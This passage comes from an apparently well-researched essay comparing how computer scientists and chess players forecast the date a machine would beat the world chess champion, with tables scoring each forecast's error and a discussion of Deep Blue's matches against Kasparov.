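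The rating gain from each doubling of speed alone was probably even lower than the match result suggests. Deep Blue was about 360 points stronger than Deep Thought after eight doublings, or 44 points per doubling, but some of that gain came from better evaluation and preparation. Regan, in *The New Chess World Champion* (2014), reports that people estimated a doubling to be worth 50 points around 2004 and closer to 30 ten years later.

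Earlier doublings had raised ratings more. Moravec (1998), in *Robot*, attributes the rise of chess machines to a handful of good ideas and especially to a ten-millionfold increase, or about 23 doublings, in the number of move sequences they could explore. If the earliest programs played at a beginner's level, somewhere between 600 and 1000, the average doubling added 80 to 100 points, compared with about half that for the last eight.

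The gains shrink because a deeper search helps only when it leads the program to choose a better move. A weak program misses simple captures and threats, so searching an extra ply often changes its choice, while a strong program has usually found a good move already. Draws shrink the gains further, because a player in a slightly worse position can often still draw. Regan points out that if a player rated 2800 can draw just one game in fifty against a machine, the machine's rating can't rise above about 3600.

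Rocks had used a similar argument in his 1989 column to explain why he doubted Berliner. He thought tactics matter less as players get stronger, so better tactics alone would improve a machine's play only up to a point. He was right that the gains would shrink, but he had no figure for how much, so he couldn't say whether a machine would stop short of Kasparov or pass him.

Diminishing returns explain why the 3400 rating was wrong, but not why the date was missed. Even at 40 points per doubling, a machine that searched a billion positions a second would have been rated about 3015, making it a clear favorite against Kasparov. The date was wrong because no such machine existed in 1992. The plan required speed to double more than ten times in about two years, but the builders took almost nine years to double it eight times.

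Robinson's calculation also greatly overestimated speed. It assumed that individual processors would become about 30 times as fast in five years and that running a thousand of them together would give another factor of 250. Starting from 500,000 positions a second, that gives 3.75 billion, almost nineteen times as many as Deep Blue searched in 1997. The predicted rating, "somewhere near 3000", was still close. At 40 points per doubling, a nineteenfold overestimate of speed adds only about 170 points, and leaving out any gain from better chess knowledge lowered the prediction.

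Robinson also warned that the best grandmasters might defeat such an unbalanced machine with deep positional play, and that computer scientists should avoid the overconfidence that had lost them their bets with Levy.

Matching Kasparov required less speed than either plan assumed. Deep Thought was rated about 300 points below him. At 40 points per doubling of speed, closing that gap would take seven and a half doublings, to about 136 million positions a second.

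## What did Kasparov and his contemporaries predict?

Kasparov did not think a computer could ever beat him through speed alone. He said in 1988 that no grandmaster would lose to a computer before 2000, in 1989 that he would never lose to one, and in 1990 that a very fast machine might beat most grandmasters but not the best two. Evidence against these predictions emerged at different times.

### Larsen's defeat

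Kasparov gave the first forecast in Paris in January 1988 and added that he would be happy to advise any grandmaster who had difficulty with computers. Ten months later, at a tournament in Long Beach, California, Deep Thought beat Larsen, whom Rocks placed among the world's top fifty players.

Deep Thought's other results show that its win over Larsen was no accident. Hsu and colleagues report that it won five other games in the tournament, drew one and lost one, and tied for first place with the grandmaster Tony Miles. By the summer of 1990 it had scored 50 per cent in ten games against grandmasters and 86 per cent in fourteen against international masters. Kasparov had underestimated the general strength of machines, so his forecast would have failed soon even if Larsen had won.

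The trend of the time also implied an earlier date than the forecast. At 41 points a year from Belle's 2200, a machine would reach 2500 on the American scale in 1990, or on the international scale in about 1994. Grandmasters would stay safe until 2000 only if progress slowed sharply, and Kasparov gave no reason in his recorded answer to expect that.

### "Never"

Kasparov told the French magazine in 1989 that no machine would ever beat him. The interviewer had just reminded him that computers had beaten Larsen and the Hungarian grandmaster Lajos Portisch, who lost to one called Leonardo. In the full answer, which Winter translates, Kasparov said that no program would ever surpass human intelligence, in which he included intuition and imagination. He asked whether the interviewer could see a machine writing a novel or poetry.

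Smyslov had argued the same way in 1963, using music instead of literature. The argument was harder to defend in 1989, because Deep Thought was already beating grandmasters without any imagination. Bob Meadley, one of Winter's readers, objected that Capablanca had been world champion even though people often called his play machine-like, so perhaps sound technique would be enough.

In 1989, the chess historian Winter wrote that machines might learn to plan for the long term, or might become so good at calculating that their poor planning hardly mattered. He described the issue better than Kasparov, who argued only about the first possibility.

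After beating Deep Thought 2–0 in October 1989, Kasparov predicted that machines would be able to beat strong grandmasters in two or three years, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Chess Champ Mates Computer* (1989). He was about right if he meant beating them regularly, but about three years too late if one win counts, because Deep Thought had already beaten Larsen. Although he had just won both games, his new date was eight or nine years earlier than the one he had given 21 months before.

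### "But not Karpov and me!"

Kasparov conceded that the Deep Thought team's planned machine, which would search a billion positions a second, might beat ordinary grandmasters, but not Karpov or himself. He reasoned that the very best players should be able to prepare for a machine's particular weaknesses.

This was a much better argument than the one about novels. Levy had beaten programs by steering them into positions they handled badly, and extra speed would not necessarily fix such weaknesses. *Man Versus Machine* (Müller and Schaeffer, 2018) lists several that grandmasters found in the programs of the period. The programs played poorly in closed positions, where locked pawns leave little to calculate, and they rarely rated any positional advantage as worth a pawn. They could also fail to detect that a piece was permanently trapped.

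Before the 1989 match, Kasparov studied Deep Thought's earlier games and found that it was vulnerable to slow strategic squeezes and played badly in openings it seldom used, according to The Spectator. He exploited both weaknesses. In the first game he slowly squeezed the machine until it was shuffling its king about, and in the second he won its queen on move 18. Soon afterwards he was at Harvard when an IBM representative announced the billion-position machine. According to a newsgroup report in Chess for All Ages' *Deep Thought/Blue in the Early 1990s* (2015), he replied that once computers were strong enough to worry him, he would take the time to find a way to deal with them.

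Hsu predicted that he would have to resign for Deep Thought between moves 40 and 60 of its game against Karpov in February 1990. He resigned on move 65, but the machine had reached a drawn endgame before misplaying it. Hsu thought Karpov had prepared less than Kasparov, and Karpov was also tired from a long journey. The game therefore fits Kasparov's view that preparation mattered, but it casts some doubt on his confidence in Karpov.

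Bronstein's results were the best evidence that preparation helped against computers. He played in the Aegon tournaments in The Hague, where every game matched a person against a computer. In 1990 he lost two of his six games, one of them to the program Hitech. He then worked out that programs overrated their positions when they were a pawn ahead, so he gave up pawns and attacked their kings. In 1992 and 1993, in his late sixties, he scored 11½ points out of 12.

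The same tournaments also showed the limits of preparation. In 1993 the computers outscored the people for the first time, by 98½ to 93½, and in 1995 and 1996 they won easily. Most of the human players were much weaker than Kasparov, but they had the same opportunity to study the programs. Programmers could also study the games their programs lost and fix the faults. Kasparov's argument held only if he could find weaknesses faster than IBM could remove them, and he could not find them without seeing the machine's games.

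Larsen was even more sceptical, even though he had lost to Deep Thought in 1988. In February 1993 he beat a prototype of Deep Blue 2½–1½ in Copenhagen. He called it nonsense to think that IBM could build a machine to beat Kasparov in 1994, and suggested "Maybe in twenty more years". He was right about 1994, but Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, sixteen years earlier than Larsen's guess.

### The 1996 match

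Kasparov predicted that he would win the 1996 match 4–2, according to The Forward's *20 Years Ago, Deep Blue Beat Garry Kasparov* (2017), which takes this from his book *Deep Thinking*. The English grandmaster Raymond Keene predicted the same score, as he recalls in *Mind-bending* (1997), and both were right. Levy claimed that Kasparov could win 6–0, but a forecast of that score would have underrated the machine by two points.

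IBM's team was more hopeful. Horgan (1996) interviewed its members three weeks after the match for *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move*. Murray Campbell said he had felt strongly that Deep Blue would be as good as Kasparov, which implies a score of about 3–3, one point more than the machine scored. Campbell also remembered outsiders predicting a big win for Deep Blue, though he named nobody. Monty Newborn, who organized the match, said in Comeau's *On the scene with Deep Blue II* that most chess players had expected the machine to do much worse than it did.

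The match seemed to support Kasparov's argument. He lost the first game, changed his style, and scored four points from the next five games. In the last game he locked up the position and pushed the machine back until it had no sensible moves. During the match he called himself a "cautious optimist" about the human brain and said that some horizons would be very difficult for a computer to cross (Maclean's, *Chess Master Beats Computer*, 1996), a much weaker claim than saying a computer would never cross them.

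The match was closer than it looks from the final score. Kasparov offered a draw on move 23 of the fifth game, with the score at 2–2. IBM declined, and Deep Blue lost the game. A draw would have left the players level with one game to go.

Many observers expected Kasparov's advantage to keep growing if the two played on. IBM's programmers had reasons to disagree. Campbell pointed out that they could have changed the program between games to fix its weaknesses, but had chosen not to. Asked when Deep Blue would beat Kasparov, Hsu said that there was always an element of chance and that it could happen next time "even with the same machine".

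### Forecasts for the rematch

Schaeffer and Plaat (1997) report in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* that, before the 1997 match, most experts expected Kasparov to score at least four points out of six. Jonathan Schaeffer, who had written a strong chess program and later the checkers program Chinook, doesn't give his own forecast in the article, but he and Plaat write that most of the computer chess community did not yet expect a machine to win.

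Keene again predicted that Kasparov would win 4–2, arguing that computers were still poor at long-range planning and that Kasparov had learned how they "think". He predicted this even though he thought the new machine could search a billion positions a second, five times its real speed. Lake (1997), at the University of Alberta, also predicted 4–2. Robert Levinson, a computer scientist whose chess program learned from experience, told UCSC that he was confident Kasparov would win, though he expected a stiff challenge. He said a Deep Blue victory would be "mind-blowing".

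The grandmaster Yasser Seirawan commented on the match for the audience in New York. In *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* by Seirawan, Simon and Munakata (1997), he admits that he had expected Kasparov to win "quite easily", though he calls a human defeat inevitable, whether in 1997 or 2007. Vladimir Kramnik, who later took the world title from Kasparov, writes in his foreword to Müller and Schaeffer's book that he had been sure Kasparov would win both matches.

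C. J. Tan, the manager of the Deep Blue team, was one of the few optimists. He said in Discover's *Deeper Blue?* that the 1996 match had been an experiment and that this time he had "very high confidence that we will do very well", though he didn't quite predict a win.

| Forecaster | Background | 1996 match | 1997 match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kasparov | Chess player | Wins 4–2 | |
| Keene | Chess player | Kasparov 4–2 | Kasparov 4–2 |
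| Kramnik | Chess player | Kasparov wins | Kasparov wins |
| Seirawan | Chess player | | Kasparov wins easily |
| Levy | Dual expert | Kasparov could win 6–0 | Machine improves too little to win |
| Levinson | Computer scientist | | Kasparov wins, with difficulty |
| Campbell | Chess programmer | About even | |
| Tan | IBM team manager | | Machine does "very well" |
| **Result** | | **Kasparov 4–2** | **Deep Blue 3½–2½** |

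Some of these forecasts come from recollections after the match. People who admit they were wrong are probably telling the truth. Anyone who had expected Deep Blue to win had a good reason to say so afterwards, but hardly anyone outside IBM did. A prediction that Kasparov would win 4–2 gave the machine 1½ points too few.

### Was it reasonable to back Kasparov?

Schaeffer and Plaat note that Kasparov had just scored 8½ out of 11 at Linares in Spain, beating each of the players who finished second to sixth, and that his rating had risen to a record 2820. Newborn estimated Deep Blue's rating at 2700, based on the 1996 match, and thought that doubling its speed would add at least 60 points. That would put it at 2760 or higher, at most 60 points below Kasparov.

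The ratings alone don't give the chance of an upset, because an expected score can come from many draws or from few. Kasparov and Deep Blue drew five of their twelve games in the two matches, so suppose that 40 per cent of games are draws. With a 60-point disadvantage, Deep Blue's expected score per game is 0.4145. Draws supply 0.2 of that, so the machine wins 21.45 per cent of games and loses 38.55 per cent. The chance of w wins and l losses in six games is

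6! / (w! × l! × (6 − w − l)!) × 0.2145^w × 0.3855^l × 0.4^(6 − w − l)

This calculation gives a 6.8 per cent chance of the actual result, which was two wins, one loss and three draws for Deep Blue. Adding the probabilities of every combination with more wins than losses gives Deep Blue a 21 per cent chance of winning the match. The table shows the same calculation for a machine no better than in 1996 and for one equal to Kasparov.

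| Kasparov's rating lead | Deep Blue wins | 3–3 | Kasparov wins | Kasparov scores 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 points (as in 1996) | 7% | 11% | 82% | 64% |
| 60 points | 21% | 18% | 62% | 41% |
| None | 40% | 20% | 40% | 22% |

Backing Kasparov was therefore reasonable, and an event with a one-in-five chance is not very surprising. But the experts expected him to score at least four points, which was likely only if the machine had hardly improved. Seirawan's "quite easily" was also too strong. The calculation treats the games as independent, which probably understates Deep Blue's chances a little, since a person, unlike a machine, can become tired or discouraged during a match.

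The figure of 60 points also leaves out any improvement in the machine's chess knowledge. Herbert Simon and Toshinori Munakata argued after the match that better knowledge had mattered more than speed. If each extra ply takes four or five times as much work, doubling the speed deepens the search by at most half a ply. Yet the grandmasters watching saw a clear change in the machine's play, especially in its ability to treat different kinds of positions differently. Simon was not a neutral judge, since he had believed since the 1950s that knowledge was the key to good play. But Schaeffer and Plaat also thought the biggest improvements were in how the program judged positions.

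Outsiders had little chance to measure Deep Blue's strength before the match. IBM had announced that the machine was about twice as fast as before, and people knew that Joel Benjamin had been working on it full-time since August 1996. A smaller version, Deep Blue Junior, had toured the country playing exhibition games, but IBM kept the full machine's preparation secret. The public learned only after the match that the Spanish grandmaster Miguel Illescas had also tested the program, and that Gerald Tesauro, the author of a world-class backgammon program, had helped to tune it.

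The secrecy undermined Kasparov's argument from preparation. He had studied Deep Thought's games before playing it in 1989, and in 1996 he learned about Deep Blue during the match, losing the first game and then playing five more. In 1997 he had no games by the new machine to study. At the press conference after the match, he called accepting IBM's conditions his biggest mistake, according to Sports Illustrated's *Tangled Up in Blue* (1997).

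Kasparov could still have allowed for what he didn't know. Schaeffer and Plaat blame his poor preparation partly on his refusal to believe that Deep Blue could play much better than programs sold in shops. After the match, Kasparov wrote that he had followed the conventional advice to avoid early confrontations with computers and wait for their positional mistakes. This worked perfectly in the first game but in none of the later ones.

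In the second game, Deep Blue passed up an immediate gain to keep control of the position, which Kasparov had thought no machine would do. He resigned in a position that analysts soon found to be a draw, losing half a point. According to Collins in *Garry Kasparov's Deep Thinking*, Kasparov explained that he wasn't looking for chances because he assumed a computer would have seen them.

If Kasparov had found the draw and the other games had ended the same way, the match would have finished 3–3. But Deep Blue had also missed a draw in the first game, and correcting both mistakes would return the score to 3½–2½ for the machine. Kasparov then missed at least one win in the fourth game, and lost the sixth after playing two familiar opening moves in the wrong order. A few such mistakes can decide a six-game match, so the result alone was weak evidence that the forecasters had misjudged the players'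 strength.

Kramnik later found some evidence in their favor. While preparing for a match of his own, he went through the 1997 games with the program Fritz on a laptop. He had expected Deep Blue to be much stronger than Fritz, but he thought Fritz chose slightly better moves in positional decisions. He couldn't understand how Kasparov had lost.

Just after the 1997 match, Frederic Friedel, who was on Kasparov's team, told Sports Illustrated that the computer would be unbeatable in five or ten years, because Kasparov would understand more about chess but would still make mistakes. His forecast was good, as machine ratings passed all human ratings in 2005 or 2006, eight or nine years later. Kasparov himself demanded a ten-game rematch and offered to let the winner take all the money, but Deep Blue never played again.

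### What Kasparov thought later

By 2017 Kasparov had changed his mind about much of this. In a passage from *Deep Thinking* that The Wall Street Journal (2017) quotes, he writes that the match showed little beyond "what we already knew was inevitable", namely that a machine would beat the champion "sometime around the year 2000". This fairly summarizes what specialists believed, since the median answer in the Edmonton poll was about 2000. But in public that year Kasparov said "never". He may have been more realistic in private, or hindsight may have changed his memory.

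Kasparov's description of the general pattern is more useful to a forecaster. In it, people dominate for thousands of years, machines compete weakly for a few decades, the two sides struggle for a few years, and then it is "game over". Only nine years separated Larsen's defeat from Kasparov's. At Harvard, Kasparov had promised to start worrying when machines threatened him personally, but a champion who waited that long would have very little warning.

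In a December 2016 podcast quoted in Rare Historical Photos' *The Day a Computer Beat the Chess World Champion*, Kasparov said that his respect for the Deep Blue team had risen, while his opinion of his own play and the machine's had fallen. This agrees with Kramnik's analysis and makes the forecasts for 1997 look better than the forecast of "never". Kasparov may well have been right that he could beat that particular machine, but his mistake in 1989 was to extend this confidence to every future machine.

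*Kasparov on machine intelligence* (Friedel, 2026) excerpts an August 2026 interview in which Kasparov offered another explanation. He said that chess had turned out to be relatively easy for machines, and that the scale of improvement had been "impossible to conceive". But in 1990 the people building chess machines were already planning one five times as fast as the machine that eventually beat him, and he had said he could handle that speed.

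## Which group was more accurate?

In most of the recorded forecasts, computer scientists expected machines to win earlier than they did, and chess players expected them to win later or never. This pattern holds best for the years before 1970. By the 1980s, the typical forecast among people who followed computer chess was only a few years too late.

Kristof (1982) reported three more forecasts in an August newspaper article, *Computers near supremacy across the chessboard*. Berliner was sure that a machine would win the title before 2000 and guessed that it would happen about 1990. Hyatt thought it would probably happen within twenty years. The New York grandmaster Edmar Mednis said computers would never challenge the best players. He admitted that programs played well, but argued that further progress would get harder, just as a runner who can do a mile in four minutes can't necessarily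 do it in two. In 1990 the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that a computer would beat the champion by 1998, according to AGIRecord, a website that collects failed forecasts about AI.

In the table, "title" means beating the reigning champion in a match (1997), "grandmaster" means beating one in a tournament (1988), and "Levy" means beating him in a match (1989).

| Made in | Forecaster | Background | Event | Predicted date | Error in years |
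|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Simon and Newell | Computer scientists | Title | By 1967 | −30 |
| 1963 | Averbakh | Chess player | Grandmaster | About 1998 | +10 |
| 1963 | Smyslov | Chess player | Title | Never | "never" |
| 1963 | Bronstein | Chess player | Separate machine championship | By 2000 | 0 |
| 1968 | McCarthy and Michie | Computer scientists | Levy | By 1978 | −11 |
| 1968 | Levy | Dual expert | Levy | Not before 1978 | 0 |
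| about 1969 | Papert | Computer scientist | Levy | By 1974 | −15 |
| about 1971 | Kozdrowicki | Chess programmer | Levy | By 1978 | −11 |
| 1973 | Levy | Dual expert | International master strength | Not before 2000 | about +10 |
| 1973 | Levy | Dual expert | Title | Never | "never" |
| 1975 | Smyslov | Chess player | Grandmaster | Never | "never" |
| 1978 | Levy | Dual expert | Title | 1988–1998 | 0 |
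| 1979 | Levy | Dual expert | Levy | Not before 1984 | 0 |
| 1981 | Newborn | Computer scientist | Title | By 1986 | −11 |
| 1981 | Valvo | Chess player | Title | 1991 | −6 |
| 1981 | The Spracklens | Chess programmers | Title | 1996 | −1 |
| 1981 | Thompson | Chess programmer | Title | After 2001 | at least +4 |
| 1982 | Berliner | Dual expert | Title | About 1990 | −7 |
| 1982 | Hyatt | Chess programmer | Title | By 2002 | 0 |
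| 1982 | Mednis | Chess player | Title | Never | "never" |
| 1984 | Levy | Dual expert | Grandmaster | By 1994 | 0 |
| 1986 | Levy's trend line | Dual expert | Title | 1994 | −3 |
| 1988 | Kasparov | Chess player | Grandmaster | Not before 2000 | at least +12 |
| 1988–89 | Berliner | Dual expert | Title | By 1991 or 1993 | −6 or −4 |
| 1989 | Hsu | Chess programmer | Title | 1994 | −3 |
| 1989 | Kaufman | Dual expert | Title | 1995 | −2 |
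| 1989 | Hyatt | Chess programmer | Title | 2000 | +3 |
| 1989 | Levy | Dual expert | Title | 2014 | +17 |
| 1989 | Cahlander | Computer engineer | Title | Never | "never" |
| 1989 | McCarthy | Computer scientist | Title | 1992 | −5 |
| 1989 | Kasparov | Chess player | Title | Never | "never" |
| 1990 | Deep Thought team | Chess programmers | Title | 1992 | −5 |
| 1990 | Adams | Computing association | Title | By 1994 | −3 |
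| 1990 | Kurzweil | Inventor in computing | Title | By 1998 | 0 |
| 1993 | Hyatt | Chess programmer | Title | 2010–2020 | +13 |
| 1993 | Larsen | Chess player | Title | About 2013 | +16 |

### The three periods

In the next table, "computer scientists" includes chess programmers and others in computing. A forecast is "in range" if the event happened within the period it allowed. For the medians, "never" ranks after every dated forecast.

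| Period | Computer scientists | Chess players | Dual experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| To 1970 | 3 early; median −15 | 1 in range, 2 late; median +10 | 1 in range |
| 1971–1985 | 3 early, 1 in range, 1 late; median −1 | 1 early, 2 late; median "never" | 1 early, 3 in range, 2 late; median 0 |
| 1986–1997 | 4 early, 1 in range, 3 late; median −1.5 | 3 late; median +16 | 3 early, 1 late; median −2.5 |

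Ten of the sixteen forecasts by computer scientists were too early, and seven of the nine by chess players were too late. The computer scientists' median forecast improved from 15 years too early to about one year too early after 1970, while the chess players' median did not improve. Some of the computer scientists' improvement was automatic, since later forecasts had less room to be too early.

If each person or pair in the table is counted only once, and anyone whose forecast was in range is left out, eight of eleven computing forecasters were too early and five of six players were too late. If profession had no effect on the direction of the error, a split at least this lopsided would still occur by chance about 4 per cent of the time. Counting Levy's betting opponents as a single result raises the figure to about 8 per cent. The difference between the groups is probably real, but the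 evidence is weak.

### The exceptions

Thompson and Hyatt knew as much as anyone about how programs worked, but they still predicted dates that were too late. Hyatt's forecasts also got worse as the match approached. His 1982 forecast was right, though it gave a twenty-year window. His 1989 forecast was three years too late, and his 1993 forecast was thirteen years too late.

Valvo is the only chess player in the table who predicted too early a date. He was an unusual master because he directed computer tournaments and spent more time around programs than most players did.

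Averbakh and Fischer both thought a machine could succeed, as did some other chess people. Winter reprints a 1948 remark by the chess author Fred Reinfeld that a book called "Robot's 1000 Best Games" might appear one day. At the world computer championship in Toronto, described in Sports Illustrated's *Let's go, big beige machine!* (1977), Botvinnik argued that people get tired and learn slowly, while a computer is fast and has a great memory. The 92-year-old master Edward Lasker disagreed, saying "Some thoughts you can't program." Only three of the chess players in the table said "never". But players who expected a machine to win eventually could still predict too late a date. Averbakh's date for a machine beating a grandmaster was ten years too late.

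Levy made eight of the eleven forecasts by dual experts, so the group's results mostly reflect his accuracy. The other three, by Berliner and Kaufman, all predicted dates that were too early, although both men were strong players.

The larger samples, from Los Angeles and Edmonton, fit the simple summary less well than the named forecasters do. Both groups included many people in computing, but each group's predictions centered on about 2000, three years too late.

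The newsgroup discussion that Phelps and Whitley began in March 1993 provides another small sample. Besides Hyatt, Wedding and Rubin, four readers gave dates for a machine to reach or beat the champion. Phelps said early 1994, Paul Hsieh about 1996, Roy Eassa 2003 and Abhay Thorat 2008. The middle answer of the seven was 2008, eleven years too late, although the match was only four years away. The group as a whole was therefore not too optimistic about machines. Most of these readers' qualifications are unknown, but Phelps worked for a computer company and Hyatt taught computer science.

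By the eve of the 1997 match, the two professions mostly agreed that Kasparov would win.

### Levy's review

After the match, Levy's article *Crystal Balls: The Meta-Science of Prediction in Computer Chess* (1997) reviewed predictions from the previous two decades, a period that excluded Simon and Newell's forecast and his own bet with McCarthy. Levy asked who had been almost right and how far off they were. He then compared these educated guesses with two extrapolations, one based on the number of positions a machine examined per second and the other on the yearly improvement in playing strength.

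He considered whether the match meant that Deep Blue was now stronger than Kasparov, but concluded only that it was clearly among the world's top four players, with Kasparov, Karpov and Viswanathan Anand. He also assumed that another match would take place only if the world title was at stake.

Both kinds of extrapolation work well with figures from around 1990. In August 1988, Deep Thought was about 300 rating points below Kasparov. A machine gaining 41 points a year would close that gap in 7.3 years, at the end of 1995.

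The speed-based method depends on how often machine speed doubles and how many rating points each doubling adds. Speed doubled about eight times between Chess 4.8 in February 1979 and Deep Thought in August 1988, or once every 1.2 years. If each doubling adds 40 points, closing the gap takes 7.5 doublings, or about nine years, which gives a date of 1997. If each doubling adds 77 points, the figure the Deep Thought team relied on, it takes 3.9 doublings, which gives 1993.

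These calculations give dates between 1993 and 1997, while the median expert in Edmonton said 2000. Hsu and Kaufman gave dates in that range, and Hyatt and Levy gave later ones. The extrapolations were therefore slightly more accurate than the typical expert. They also depend on their starting point, since the same rating trend drawn from Belle in 1983 gives 2000.

Both methods predict when a machine would be as strong as the champion, not when it would win a match, so even a perfect extrapolation could have missed the date of the match by a year or two.

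### How the scoring changes the verdict

The eight computing forecasts from 1986 to 1997 show how much depends on the method of scoring. Seven of them have dates, and their errors add up to

−3 + 3 − 5 − 5 − 3 + 0 + 13 = 0

The computer scientists' mean error in this period was zero, but that is misleading because Hyatt's +13 cancels out several forecasts that were too early, and Cahlander's "never" is left out. The median of the seven is −3, or −1.5 if Cahlander's answer is included and ranked last. Counting "never" as 2100 would raise the mean to almost +13.

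| Measure | Event in 1997 | Event in 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, "never" dropped | 0 | −8.9 |
| Median, "never" dropped | −3 | −12 |
| Median, "never" counted | −1.5 | −10 |
| Average size of error, "never" dropped | 4.6 | 10.0 |

The right-hand column uses the year when machine ratings passed all human ratings. By that standard, computer scientists' forecasts were too early throughout, even in the 1990s. Thompson's forecast of "after 2001" becomes correct. The chess players look somewhat better, with Larsen's error falling from +16 to +7. Kasparov's and Mednis's forecasts of "never" are still wrong.

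In October 1997, Crocker argued in *Re* for waiting a few more years before treating Simon and Newell's forecast as fulfilled. He thought Deep Blue would probably have failed to qualify for the championship, because IBM had built it specifically to beat Kasparov. Levy judged that it belonged in the top four, which makes this doubtful, since a player that strong would have a good chance of qualifying. Chabris, in *Brave New Chess World*, considered Kasparov still the champion only because the match was not for his title. The match is still the better test for most of these forecasts, because they were about beating the champion.

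Excluding "never" affects the chess players most, since four of their nine forecasts were "never", compared with one of the sixteen from computer scientists. Without these answers, the average error in either direction is 8.8 years for the players and 7.7 for the computer scientists, so the groups look almost equally accurate. If "never" counts as the largest error, the median size of the error is sixteen years for the players and five for the computer scientists. Excluding "never" therefore favors the players, because it removes their least accurate forecasts.

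Measuring errors in years also makes people who forecast further ahead look worse. According to the encyclopedia entry *A Prediction Ahead of its Time*, Simon noted that he had been off by a factor of four, predicting ten years when it took forty. Measuring errors as ratios changes how accurate other forecasts look.

| Forecast of the title | Years predicted | Years it took | Error as a factor |
|---|---|---|---|
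| Simon and Newell, 1957 | 10 | 40 | 4.0 too short |
| Newborn, 1981 | 5 | 16 | 3.2 too short |
| McCarthy, 1989 | 3 | 8 | 2.7 too short |
| Deep Thought team, 1990 | 2 | 7 | 3.5 too short |
| Levy, 1989 | 25 | 8 | 3.1 too long |
| Hyatt, 1993 | 17 | 4 | 4.3 too long |
| Larsen, 1993 | 20 | 4 | 5.0 too long |

Measured by the ratio between predicted and actual time, the Deep Thought team did almost as badly as Simon and Newell, although its error was five years rather than thirty. Hyatt and Larsen did slightly worse than Simon and Newell, despite having far more evidence. This measure is fairer to early forecasters, but it penalizes errors heavily when the event is close. Kasparov's 1988 forecast allowed at least twelve years for something that took ten months, so it was off by a factor of about fourteen.

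The players' forecasts were later than the computer scientists' under all of these methods. The choice of method affects whether the computer scientists' forecasts from the 1980s and 1990s appear noticeably too early or about right, and how much more accurate they appear than the players'.

### Which forecasts survived

People tend to remember bad predictions better than good ones. A blog post called *Expert Opinion* (2010) puts the grandmaster Luděk Pachman's 1963 comments on chess automata next to General Custer's confidence at Little Big Horn. AGIRecord lists Kurzweil's chess prediction, which it notes was correct, because he published it along with others that failed. Averbakh's forecast survives because one of Winter's readers noticed a paragraph in an old British magazine.

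The record favors memorable mistakes, which probably exaggerates the difference between the groups. Computer scientists are remembered for bold deadlines that passed without a champion machine, and grandmasters for saying "never". A programmer who said "around 2000" in 1981 was only three years off, but the record doesn't name the programmer. The best protection against this bias is a set of answers to one question, published regardless of who was right. For chess players, the closest example is the Moscow discussion of 1963, where the three answers ranged from a correct forecast to "never".

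Unlike McCarthy and Newborn, many chess players were also predicting the results of their own games. When journalists asked Kasparov whether a machine would beat him, he had good reasons to sound confident, whatever he privately believed.

Computer scientists had reasons to sound optimistic. Carnegie Mellon offered the $100,000 Fredkin Prize for the first program to win the world championship, and interest on that money paid for other prizes and competitions. Berliner, who worked there, told Kristof there was "no question" that someone would win the prize. A funder would find a machine champion in 1990 more attractive than one in 2020. But Thompson and Hyatt also built chess machines and gave late dates, so these incentives did not make everyone optimistic.

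Levy had reasons to favor either side. He told the Computer History Museum that publicity from the bet had greatly helped his career. But from 1977 to 1979 he also helped Texas Instruments develop a chess program, and he used the money to set up his own software business. His partner, Kevin O'Connell, told Kristof that Levy had renewed the bet for only five years because his own programs would soon be able to beat him, a claim that was also good advertising for the programs.

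Hardly anyone gave a probability, so the scores don't distinguish tentative guesses from firm convictions. For example, Berliner said in 1982 that he was certain a machine would win the title by 2000, which was right, and that his best guess was 1990, which was seven years too early. If Kristof had printed only the first prediction, Berliner would have been scored as having an error of zero.

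## Why did chess expertise not prevent error?

A grandmaster could judge better than almost anyone how well a machine was playing. Yet most of the chess players' forecasts were too late, and several were "never". Masters may have assumed a machine had to think as they did, or they may have overrated human play. They may have focused on the machines' weaknesses instead of their progress, come to distrust all forecasts because earlier ones had failed, or had personal reasons to hope machines would fall short. Each explanation has some evidence behind it, but most of the explanations also apply to computer scientists.

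### Judging machines by how masters think

In de Groot's think-aloud experiments, masters and grandmasters did not analyze more possibilities than the players just below them. According to Hoekenga (2007), in *Mind over Machine*, they went straight to better ones. The psychologist Neil Charness later followed one player for nine years, from weak amateur to one of Canada's leading masters. The player improved by learning more about positions and strategy, and analyzed no more extensively at the end than at the beginning. Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, cite an estimate by William Chase and Herbert Simon that a master instantly recognizes between 50,000 and 100,000 patterns.

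Masters' own experience suggested that players did not get better by searching more, so a program with little chess knowledge that searched a lot must have looked to them like a weak player working very hard. But machines did improve by searching more, gaining about 200 rating points per extra ply.

Kasparov took this view to its conclusion in 1989, after beating Deep Thought. Hoekenga quotes him as saying that a computer able to beat the world champion could also "write the best plays" and know everything about history, literature and people. Kasparov thought such a computer was impossible, and forecasting "never" made sense if beating him required all those abilities.

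The computer scientist Douglas Hofstadter had reasoned in much the same way ten years earlier. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), he thought that any chess programs able to beat everyone would be "programs of general intelligence", as temperamental as people, and that one of them might turn down a game because it preferred to talk about poetry. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, recalls finding this far-fetched even in 1979, though he says hindsight may have affected his memory (Davis, in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*). In February 1996, after Deep Blue won its first game against Kasparov, Hofstadter said he had been wrong to think that chess required thought, and compared the machine's play to flying without flapping wings.

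Simon had made the same assumption. The Spokesman-Review reported in 1996 that he had not understood that brute force, rather than selectivity, would bring computers level with people. Hsu and colleagues divide the early programmers into an "emulation camp", which wanted computers to play as people do, and an "engineering camp", which accepted whatever worked on a computer. They write that the emulation camp had most of the influence at first.

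The assumption that a machine would need human judgment can explain why the errors were large, but not why the players mostly predicted too late a date. The same assumption led Simon to predict ten years and Kasparov to predict "never", because anyone who makes it has to guess when somebody will program human judgment, and that guess depends on how hard the task seems. The assumption also explains the later forecasts poorly. By 1990 both Kasparov and Larsen had played Deep Thought and knew that it beat grandmasters by searching, yet they still predicted that the champion was safe.

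The builders of Deep Thought had a practical version of the same problem. In *The Current and Future Role of Chess in Artificial Intelligence* (Levinson, Hsu and colleagues, 1991), a set of short papers for a conference panel, Hsu reports that capable chess experts revised the machine's scoring formula several times without significantly improving it. Their changes occasionally made its play worse, which Hsu blamed on their prejudices. The team instead had the computer adjust about 120 settings to fit the moves masters had played in 900 games. The resulting formula was about as good as those other academic programmers had tuned by hand.

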